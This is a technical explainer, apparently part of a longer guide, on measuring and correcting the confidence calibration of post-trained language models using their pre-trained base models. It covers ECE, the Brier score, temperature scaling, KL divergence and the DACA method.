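# Calibrating a post-trained language model against its pre-trained base model: methods and failure modes

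## Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. The post-training that turns a base model into an assistant usually makes it better at answering questions but worse calibrated. Since 2025, researchers have worked on methods that use the base model to correct the assistant's confidence without an answer key. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started this work by introducing Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA).

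The typical user is a team with a working assistant and a set of unlabelled questions from its own field, such as a hospital group with a few thousand multiple-choice questions on diagnosis. The team wants to know which of the assistant's answers it can act on and which a doctor should check first. It probably can't look up how well calibrated the assistant is. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

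Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, they produce the base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, they turn the base model into the post-trained model by training it further on worked examples of instructions and answers, on human preferences between pairs of answers, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a person or a program scores highly. Papers on the subject often call the base model PLM and the post-trained model PoLM.

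### From logits to a confidence

To read a confidence from a multiple-choice question, the team gives the model a prompt with the question, the options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:" at the end. For every token in its vocabulary the model then computes a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. The team keeps the four logits that belong to the letters and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

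p(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

Here z_A is the logit of the letter A, and likewise for the other letters. The letter with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the model answers A with a confidence of 0.83. This calculation excludes the probability of all tokens other than the four letters. A post-trained model that tends to begin with a phrase like "The correct answer is" may therefore put very little probability on the letters and still have a confidence of 0.83.

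Most models have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front, and evaluators differ on which one they read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects. Reading the token with the space cut the calibration error of the base model Gemma 3 4B from 7.40% to 1.74%, but the error of its post-trained version stayed at about 20% either way. Anyone comparing a base model with its post-trained descendant should settle which token to read first, since the choice can change the measured calibration of one and not the other.

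A model can also state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this signal is different from token probabilities, and that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. DACA and the methods that followed it work mainly with token probabilities.

### Measuring calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the answers with confidence p are correct with probability p. No finite test can check this directly, because almost no two answers have exactly the same confidence. So researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin.

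A reliability diagram plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only five questions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Papers usually credit it to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bins:

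ECE = sum over bins of (questions in bin / all questions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take an invented test of 200 questions in three bins (ten or fifteen is more usual):

| Confidence range | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.60 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
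| Above 0.80 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The lowest bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but ECE doesn't distinguish between the two because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. This makes it hard to evaluate any method that lowers confidence, since a model that goes from ten points overconfident to ten points underconfident has the same ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus overall accuracy. In the table, this is 78.5 − 66.5 = 12 points, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

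Binning can make the measured calibration error too low or too high. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning understates the true error, because overconfidence in one part of a bin cancels underconfidence in another. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, they estimated an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that it was at least twice that. However, finer bins hold fewer questions, so chance alone can produce gaps between confidence and accuracy that count as error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared version of ECE, this upward bias fades only if the number of bins is small relative to the sample size.

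The effect of the number of bins depends on the data. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, but the model was stating its confidence in words and used only a few round numbers, which sit close to the edges of bins. Token probabilities are more spread out. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the calibration error of a Llama 3 model on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every bin count from 10 to 25. A fall in ECE from 20 points to 8 is too large for the choice of bins to explain, but a half-point difference between two papers that use different bins probably isn't.

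ECE, as usually computed, also measures calibration only for the model's chosen answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a 50% probability to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer. A doctor would want the 10% to be calibrated too.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, 20 points in the table. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, MCE doesn't weight bins by size, so two wrong answers at a confidence of 0.7, alone in their bin, would make the MCE at least 70 points even on a test with ten thousand questions.

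The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score guards against a trick described by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, in which a model gets an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence of every answer. In the table, that would mean a confidence of 0.665 for all 200 questions, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the team decide which answers to check. Assume for simplicity that every answer in a bin has exactly the bin's average confidence. The original Brier score is 0.239, and using 0.665 for every answer lowers it to 0.223. Using each bin's real accuracy (0.55, 0.60 and 0.75) as its confidence also brings ECE to zero, and lowers the Brier score further, to 0.215.

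The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a change in it is hard to interpret alone. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports an extreme case. The Llama 3 model almost completely failed on Chinese questions, where its ECE was the worst of any language (41.9%) but its Brier score was nearly the best outside English (0.196). This is possible because a model that is wrong every time at a confidence of 0.42 has an ECE of 42% and a Brier score of only 0.18.

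### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues tried several ways to repair the confidence of neural networks after training and found that the simplest was often the best. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

p(A) = exp(z_A/T) / [exp(z_A/T) + exp(z_B/T) + exp(z_C/T) + exp(z_D/T)]

For the logits from the earlier example:

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
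|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| C | 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T grows, the four probabilities approach 0.25 each, and as T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to A. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the answer stays A and accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the answer.

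Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question, but it can change the order of confidence between questions when there are more than two options. For example, logits of 1, 0, −10 and −10 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 2.2, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75. At T = 2, the confidences are 0.62 and 0.50. A team that sends the less confident answer to a doctor would send the first answer before scaling and the second after it.

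The standard method chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on a calibration set, which is a set of questions with known answers. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct option. Suppose many questions have the logits in the table, and the correct option is A in 60% of them and B in the rest. The average loss is 0.99 at T = 1 and 0.95 at T = 2, so T = 2 is better. If A is correct in 80% of them, the losses are 0.59 and 0.75, so the original confidence at T = 1 is better. The labels affect the choice of T only through how often the model is right and how little probability it gives the correct option when it is wrong.

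The best temperature T is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is convex in 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the calibration set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. A team that labels twenty questions and finds all twenty answers correct would therefore end up with 100% confidence in every answer. To prevent this, Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1.

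Temperature scaling works well even though it fits only one parameter. For an image classifier with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues used it to cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of parameters to the same data, overfitted and raised ECE to 25.5%. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single temperature also beats more flexible token-level methods when language models answer questions. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

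### KL divergence

Methods without labels need a way to measure how far the model's probabilities are from some other set of probabilities. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and a second distribution q over the same options,

KL(p‖q) = sum over options of p × log(p/q)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Say a reference gives the four options 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. Measured from this reference, the probabilities at T = 1 in the table have a divergence of

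0.60 log(0.60/0.83) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.11) + 0.12 log(0.12/0.04) + 0.08 log(0.08/0.02) ≈ 0.18

with natural logarithms and unrounded probabilities. At T = 2 the divergence is about 0.001, so the higher temperature brings the model very close to the reference. Options that the reference takes seriously and the model nearly rules out weigh heavily. Option D contributes 0.13 to the sum, although the reference gives it only 8%. The order of the two distributions matters as well: with p and q exchanged, the 0.18 becomes 0.14.

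Log loss is a special case of KL divergence. When the reference puts all its probability on the correct option, the divergence reduces to minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that option. Temperature scaling with labels therefore minimises a KL divergence with the answer key as the reference. A method without labels uses the same procedure with a different reference.

### Why labels are scarce, and what could replace them

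Luo and colleagues point out that in medicine or advanced mathematics, only specialists can write a reliable answer key, and their time is expensive. Temperature scaling can also take many labelled questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) set aside 1,000 to fit one temperature.

A team cannot safely reuse a temperature fitted on other data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a value fitted on one dataset often fails on another. The paper promotes a rival method, but other evidence supports its claim. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide to Laya, a model that chooses among fixed options, reports a best temperature of 1.33 for questions with three to five options and 2.10 for those with eleven or more. In medicine, even a change of hospital can matter,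 so *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* checks the calibration of its screening model on images from centres absent from its training data.

Labelled temperature scaling works less well with few labels. Luo and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, they used 30% of the questions for fitting, and ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.6%. On MMLU, they fitted a separate temperature for each subject with only a small validation set, and ECE fell from 12.9% to 8.4%. Part of the remaining error on MMLU may come from the measurement, since ECE tends to be overestimated on small test sets and the MMLU figure is an average over 57 of them.

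Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a substitute for labels has little to supply. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative fitting method that picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. The only information it needs from the labels is how often the model is right on this kind of question. A reference without labels has to provide that information through its probabilities. It must cover the same options on the team's own questions, and its confidence must be close to the accuracy of the post-trained model's answers in that field. The base model can cover the same options with one extra run per question, and its confidence is often close to its own accuracy. However, its accuracy can differ from the post-trained model's where the two models choose different answers.

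## Choosing a reference model and checking that it is better calibrated

A base model is useful as a reference only if it is better calibrated than the post-trained model on the team's questions, meaning that its confidence is closer to its accuracy. If an assistant is 25 points overconfident, calibrating it against a base model that is off by 5 points can still remove most of the error. The evidence that base models are better calibrated is fairly strong for multiple-choice questions and short factual answers, but it varies between benchmarks and comes almost entirely from public ones.

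### Evidence that base models are better calibrated

The idea is older than DACA. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) among the first works to find that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 with the first observation that calibration gets worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer.

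*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2023) found that instruction tuning also tends to weaken calibration. Alpaca, a dataset with many near-identical instructions, weakened it the most, and the more varied OpenAssistant data weakened it less. More training steps made calibration worse during instruction tuning but better during pre-training.

Two series of models with public checkpoints show how the error develops over post-training. Luo and colleagues tested the Tulu models, which the research institute Ai2 built on Llama-3.1-8B. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested Ai2's Olmo2 models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short free-form answers, and took the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. The table gives the ECE before any correction:

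| Latest training stage | Tulu on MedMCQA | Olmo2 7B on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers | 25.1% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check | 25.2% | 21.2% |

No single stage of post-training accounts for the loss of calibration. DPO raised the Tulu model's calibration error by ten points, and reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. In the Olmo2 series, most of the error was already there after supervised fine-tuning. In Tan and colleagues' reliability diagrams, the Olmo2 base model lies closer to the diagonal than any of the three models trained from it, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models are also better calibrated than their post-trained versions.

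Figures from two separate groups allow a more direct comparison on MedMCQA. Luo and colleagues measured three base models, and Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, measured the post-trained versions of the same three:

| Model | ECE of base model | ECE of post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 38.0% |

The groups may have used different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain gaps as large as 14 to 34 points. The best-calibrated base model also has the worst-calibrated assistant, so a team can't judge a base model's calibration by how overconfident its assistant is.

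Post-training doesn't always make calibration much worse. Xiao and colleagues chose four models for their experiments because those models were poorly calibrated, and they left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent. If a post-trained model is already well calibrated, calibrating it against its base model has little benefit.

Second, a base model can be better calibrated than the assistant and still be poorly calibrated. Tan and colleagues also had base models assign probabilities to answers written by their post-trained versions. The ECE of these probabilities was between 3% and 11% on TriviaQA, and between 23% and 32% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. The ECE of the assistants' own confidence was higher still, at 44% to 56%, so the base models were better calibrated on both datasets. But a team that matched its assistant to the base model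 on questions like those in Natural Questions would still have a very overconfident assistant.

### Why pre-training can produce calibration

Pre-training minimises log loss on the next token, and log loss penalises any gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a large group of two-option questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss is

−0.6 log(0.7) − 0.4 log(0.3) ≈ 0.696

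If its confidence were c instead, the loss would be −0.6 log(c) − 0.4 log(1 − c). This is lowest at c = 0.6, where it equals 0.673. For any accuracy a, the loss is lowest at c = a, because its slope, −a/c + (1 − a)/(1 − c), is zero only there. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss just by changing how confident it is.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment to the probability of its top answer, based on its confidence, would lower its loss on them. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pre-training finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn. They also point out that developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue because they care about accuracy. That could explain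 why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were so overconfident.

The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer. This is trivial for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, because the next-token probabilities are those likelihoods. It is much harder for a maths problem that the model solves by writing out its reasoning first (chain of thought), because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

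Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on open-ended questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on maths. On grade-school problems, for example, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 responses gave a different one.

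In a second test, the team trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated, as the theory implies. This is a correlation within one model family on one dataset, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Why post-training can break it

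Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead of minimising log loss, and the two goals favour different probabilities. Take a question where option A has a 60% chance of being correct and option B has 40%. If the model picks A with probability q and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy puts all the probability on A, although A is wrong 40% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect.

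DPO doesn't minimise the ordinary log loss on text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B, a version of it with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was much worse calibrated than the other two.

Supervised fine-tuning also uses log loss, so the argument from pre-training should still apply, but only to questions that resemble the training data. There is no particular reason to expect a model fine-tuned on general instructions to stay calibrated on medical exams, which may be why the Tulu model already had an ECE of 14.9% after this stage. The results of Zhu and colleagues fit this account, since narrow data and long training on a small dataset harmed calibration most.

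The training targets seem to matter too. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) lowered the target probability for each correct token to slightly below 100% during supervised fine-tuning. This reduced calibration error on MMLU in every model tested, with almost no effect on accuracy. But standard pre-training also uses targets of 100%, so they are probably harmful only in combination with something else, such as a small dataset.

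Xiao and colleagues propose a more specific cause, preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that reflected this would give the preferred response 70% of the pair's combined probability, but preference training tends to push the share well above that. On multiple-choice questions, the same effect would put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. Their calibration plots are consistent with this explanation. However, their main experiments test a fix, further fine-tuning on labelled questions, that could work even if preference collapse did not cause the miscalibration.

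Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward bias more directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each response and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models, which rate responses during RLHF, consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when the response was bad. The team then retrained a reward model to reward high confidence scores only on good responses, and used it to train Llama 3 8B. The resulting model had an ECE of 12.1% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 22.2% for a model trained on the same prompts with the original reward model.

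This is good evidence that biased rewards make models overstate their confidence in words, but not that the same bias distorts the probabilities of the option letters, which DACA adjusts. The paper's results also count against the claim that RLHF always makes stated confidence worse. With direct answers, standard reinforcement learning lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B on four of the six test sets.

Tan and colleagues regard the mechanism as an open question, which seems right. The cause matters less for choosing a reference model than for fixing the training process, because a base model comes before all of these stages.

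### Which base model to use

The default reference model is the checkpoint from which the developer built the assistant. It learned from the same pre-training data, so it probably agrees with the assistant more often than an unrelated model would. This helps DACA, which fits the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. Luo, Lin and colleagues use several other base models to decide how much weight to give each question, but they still use the assistant's own base model as the target.

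For many closed models there is no public base model. Luo and colleagues therefore tried three small open base models as references for GPT-4o on MedMCQA, and for DeepSeek-V3, which has public weights but is expensive to run:

| Reference model | Its own ECE | GPT-4o after fitting | DeepSeek-V3 after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
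| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 7.0% | 6.7% |

(The Qwen2.5-7B result for DeepSeek-V3 is identical to that reference's own ECE to three decimal places, so it may be a copying error.)

Every reference removed more than 60% of the error, which shows that a reference from another family can work, at least on this dataset. Luo and colleagues also conclude that better-calibrated references give better results, but the evidence for this is thin. With three references, the rankings by calibration and by results would match by chance one time in six. The results for Llama and Qwen on GPT-4o differ by less than the variation between random splits of the data. The pattern repeats on DeepSeek-V3, but with the same references and questions, so it adds little independent support. Gemma-3-12B is also the largest of the three, so its advantage could come from its size or accuracy rather than its calibration.

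Even if the relationship is real, it is weak here. The references' own errors span five points, while the results span one point for GPT-4o and less than half a point for DeepSeek-V3. A team with a closed model would gain far more from using any of these references than from finding the best one. But all three were reasonably well calibrated, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a poorly calibrated one. It also can't show how much better GPT-4o's own base model would have done.

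With a closed model, the team also needs an API that returns the probabilities of the option letters. A written answer alone isn't enough.

### Prompt format and chat templates

A base model continues text, so the probabilities it gives the answer letters depend on whether the prompt looks like text in which a letter comes next. Tan et al. and Nakkiran et al. both put five solved examples before each question, which show the model what form the answer should take. Without them, a base model might continue with a blank line or the text of an option, and leave little probability for the letters.

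Small changes of wording may not matter much. When Luo and colleagues tried five versions of the instruction on MMLU, the uncorrected ECE of four post-trained models typically varied by only about half a point. However, all five versions had the same layout and ended with "Answer:", and base models may be more sensitive than post-trained models, which have learned to follow instructions in many forms. In *Mind the Gap*, for example, the choice of letter token changed the base model's calibration error but hardly affected that of its post-trained version.

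Chat templates are a bigger change. A template wraps the question in special tokens that mark the user's and assistant's turns. Post-trained models have seen these tokens during post-training, but a base model may never have seen them. If it hasn't, a prompt that contains them is unlike its pre-training text, and the argument that pre-training produces calibration doesn't apply. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues measured the template's effect separately, so the size of the effect is unknown.

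It is probably safest to give the base model a plain-text prompt with a few solved examples, and to give the assistant the template it will use in deployment. The team can still compare the two, since both sets of probabilities cover the same four options. Using the same plain prompt for both models would make a cleaner experiment, but the fitted temperature might then be wrong for the assistant with its deployment template.

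Two checks on the prompt need no labels. The team can add up the probabilities that the base model gives the four letters before rescaling them to sum to one. If the total is a few per cent, the rescaled confidence comes from continuations that the model gives little probability, and the prompt needs work. The team can also rearrange the options. If the base model keeps choosing B whatever text stands next to it, its probabilities carry little information about the question.

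### Why the check needs some labels

These checks can expose a bad reference, but they can't show that a model is well calibrated. Suppose a base model has an average confidence of 0.7 on the hospital group's questions. If 70% of its answers are correct, it may be well calibrated, but if only 50% are correct, it is badly overconfident. The questions and probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation on unlabelled data can distinguish them.

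Nakkiran and colleagues come closest to a way of checking calibration without an answer key. Their theory predicts whether a base model is calibrated based on how easily the model can predict its own answers. But the prediction holds only if the questions resemble the pre-training data, and a team usually can't verify that. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. A model trained on many confident repetitions of a myth can assign high probability to a false answer. Medicine has its own misconceptions, so the hospital group can't rule out the same problem.

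A small labelled sample can at least catch large calibration errors. Suppose the team draws 100 of its questions at random and has a doctor answer them. If the assistant gets 65 right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 9 points, so an average confidence of 0.92 is clearly too high. A base model that gets 60 right with an average confidence of 0.63 passes the check, although it could still be several points off.

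At this sample size, average confidence minus accuracy is a better measure than ECE, which small samples tend to inflate. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the average, so the team should also check high-confidence answers separately. A sample of 100 is too small to choose between references as close as those in the GPT-4o test. Even with 400 labels, the margin of error is nearly 5 points, about the difference between the best and worst of those three references.

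## Fitting a temperature to the reference on every question, and why it overshoots

Once the hospital group has a reference model, the most direct way to turn its probabilities into a correction is to repeat labelled temperature scaling with the base model in place of the answer key. Luo and colleagues call this naive confidence alignment and found that it tends to overshoot, making an overconfident model underconfident. DACA and the later methods keep most of the procedure but change how it treats questions on which the two models disagree.

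### The procedure

Naive alignment has four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled questions of the kind the assistant will have to answer.
2. Run the post-trained model on each question and record the logits of the options.
3. Run the base model on the same questions and record its option probabilities, without rescaling them.
4. Find the one temperature T that gives the lowest average KL divergence from the base model's probabilities to the post-trained model's rescaled probabilities.

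After that, the team divides the assistant's logits by T whenever it wants a confidence, and no longer needs the base model.

The reference, p, comes first in the divergence KL(p‖q), as it does in SupportCal and Dual-Align. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Dual-Align, which also uses the models' intermediate layers.

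With 3,000 four-option questions, the team records 12,000 logits and 12,000 reference probabilities, and uses them all to fit one number, the temperature. It could instead minimise the same divergence by changing the post-trained model's weights, which is called distillation. With billions of weights to adjust, the model could get very close to the reference, but only by reproducing the base model's answers, including the wrong ones. The team would lose much of what post-training added. The fine-tuning by Xiao and colleagues avoids this problem because its labelled questions supply correct answers.

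A temperature doesn't change which answer the model prefers, but it also can't shift probability between just two answers. If the base model prefers B and the post-trained model prefers A, a temperature can only move probability from A to B by flattening the whole distribution, which gives C and D more probability too.

### Where the best temperature lies

The algebra is simpler with b = 1/T. A large b means a low temperature, and b = 0 stands for an infinite temperature, at which all options have the same probability. For one question, let z_i be the post-trained model's logit for option i, p_i the reference's probability and q_i the post-trained model's rescaled probability:

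q_i = exp(b·z_i) / [sum over options of exp(b·z_j)]

Putting this into the formula for KL divergence gives

KL(p‖q) = sum of p_i log p_i + log[sum of exp(b·z_i)] − b × [sum of p_i z_i]

The first term doesn't contain b, so it doesn't affect the choice of temperature. The sum in the last term is the mean logit under the reference, which is the average of the post-trained model's logits weighted by the base model's probabilities.

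The slope of the loss with respect to b is

slope = [sum of q_i z_i] − [sum of p_i z_i]

or the mean logit under the rescaled model minus the mean logit under the reference. Differentiating once more gives the variance of the logits under q, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in b, and so is its average over many questions. Unless every question has four identical logits, the average has at most one minimum, and an optimiser can't get stuck in a false one.

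At a finite minimum the slope is zero. For a pool of questions this means that

average of the mean logit under the rescaled model = average of the mean logit under the reference

Luo, Lin and colleagues derived this condition for SupportCal, which gives each question its own weight. Naive alignment is the case where all the weights are equal.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the temperature, so the reference's probabilities affect the fit only through a single average. Two base models could choose different answers on hundreds of questions and still give the same temperature. Labelled temperature scaling has the same condition, except that the right-hand side is the average logit of the correct option. Naive alignment works to the extent that the base model's average approximates this one.

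The condition also shows that the questions on which the post-trained model is most confident have the most influence on the temperature. Both sides are in units of logits, so a question on which the model's logits are far apart can shift the average a lot, while one on which they are nearly equal barely changes it.

### An agreement question

Suppose the post-trained model has logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0 for the options A to D, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Both models choose A, but the post-trained model has a confidence of 97% and the base model 70%. The mean logit under the reference is

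0.70 × 6 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.60

The best temperature is the one at which the rescaled model has the same mean logit:

| Temperature | Confidence in A | Mean logit under the rescaled model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 5.88 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 79% | 5.01 | 0.023 |
| 2.47 | 70% | 4.60 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 63% | 4.23 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 53% | 3.74 | 0.066 |

At T = 2.47 the four probabilities are 0.70, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.06, very close to the reference. A single temperature can't remove the small divergence that remains. When both models choose the same answer, as they do here, naive alignment does what the team wants by lowering the inflated confidence to that of the better-calibrated model.

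### When no finite temperature is best

On some questions the loss keeps falling however high the temperature goes. To see when this happens, take the slope at b = 0. All options then have the same probability, so the mean logit under the rescaled model is just the plain average of the logits, and

slope at b = 0 = plain mean logit − mean logit under the reference

If the reference's mean is higher than the plain mean, the slope at b = 0 is negative, so the loss falls as b rises from zero. As b grows, the rescaled model puts nearly all its probability on the option with the largest logit, so its mean logit approaches that value. The reference's mean is lower because the reference gives every option some probability. The slope therefore turns positive at some point, and the best temperature is finite. If the reference's mean is equal to or below the plain mean, the slope is never negative,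 and the best choice is b = 0, an infinite temperature. Luo, Lin and colleagues proved that this condition is exact, both for a single question and for the weighted average over a pool.

At infinite temperature, each of four options has a probability of 25%. Lowering the temperature slightly raises the probability of options with above-average logits and reduces that of the others. This brings the model closer to the reference only if the reference also tends to assign higher probabilities to the options with higher logits.

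Luo and colleagues give a different condition in their Proposition 3.3. They state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the reference gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. With four options the threshold would be 0.25. Three examples show that this is wrong in both directions. The post-trained model chooses A in each of them:

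| Post-trained logits | Reference probabilities | Mean logit under the reference | Plain mean logit | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.5, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.03, 0.02 | 4.375 | 2.375 | About 2 |
| 5, 4, 4, 0 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.02, 0.66 | 1.66 | 3.25 | Infinite |
| 5, 4, 4, 0 | 0.40, 0.11, 0.11, 0.38 | 2.88 | 3.25 | Infinite |

In the first row the reference gives A only 0.20, so the proposition predicts an infinite temperature. But both models put almost all of their probability on A and B, and a very high temperature would spread half of it over C and D. In the second row A gets 0.30, above the threshold, but most of the reference's probability is on D, the post-trained model's least likely option. The third row is an agreement question, and it shows that leaving out every disagreement question doesn't guarantee a finite temperature, though such cases are probably rare.

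The error comes from one step in the published proof. Luo and colleagues correctly state that the cross-entropy (the KL divergence plus a constant) goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero, and approaches log k as the temperature goes to infinity. They then conclude that the minimum is at infinity, "assuming" that the cross-entropy is "continuous and decreasing" in the temperature. Assuming that it always decreases already puts the minimum at infinity, so the proof is circular. The assumption also fails in the first row of the table, where the cross-entropy is 1.11 at T = 1 and 0.98 at T = 2, and then rises towards log 4 ≈ 1.39.

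The proposition does hold with two options. The mean logit under the reference exceeds the unweighted mean exactly when the reference gives the chosen option a probability above one half. So on yes-or-no questions, the best temperature for any single disagreement question is infinite. With more options, the 1/k threshold is also exact if the reference divides its remaining probability equally among the other options, or if the post-trained model gives those options equal logits.

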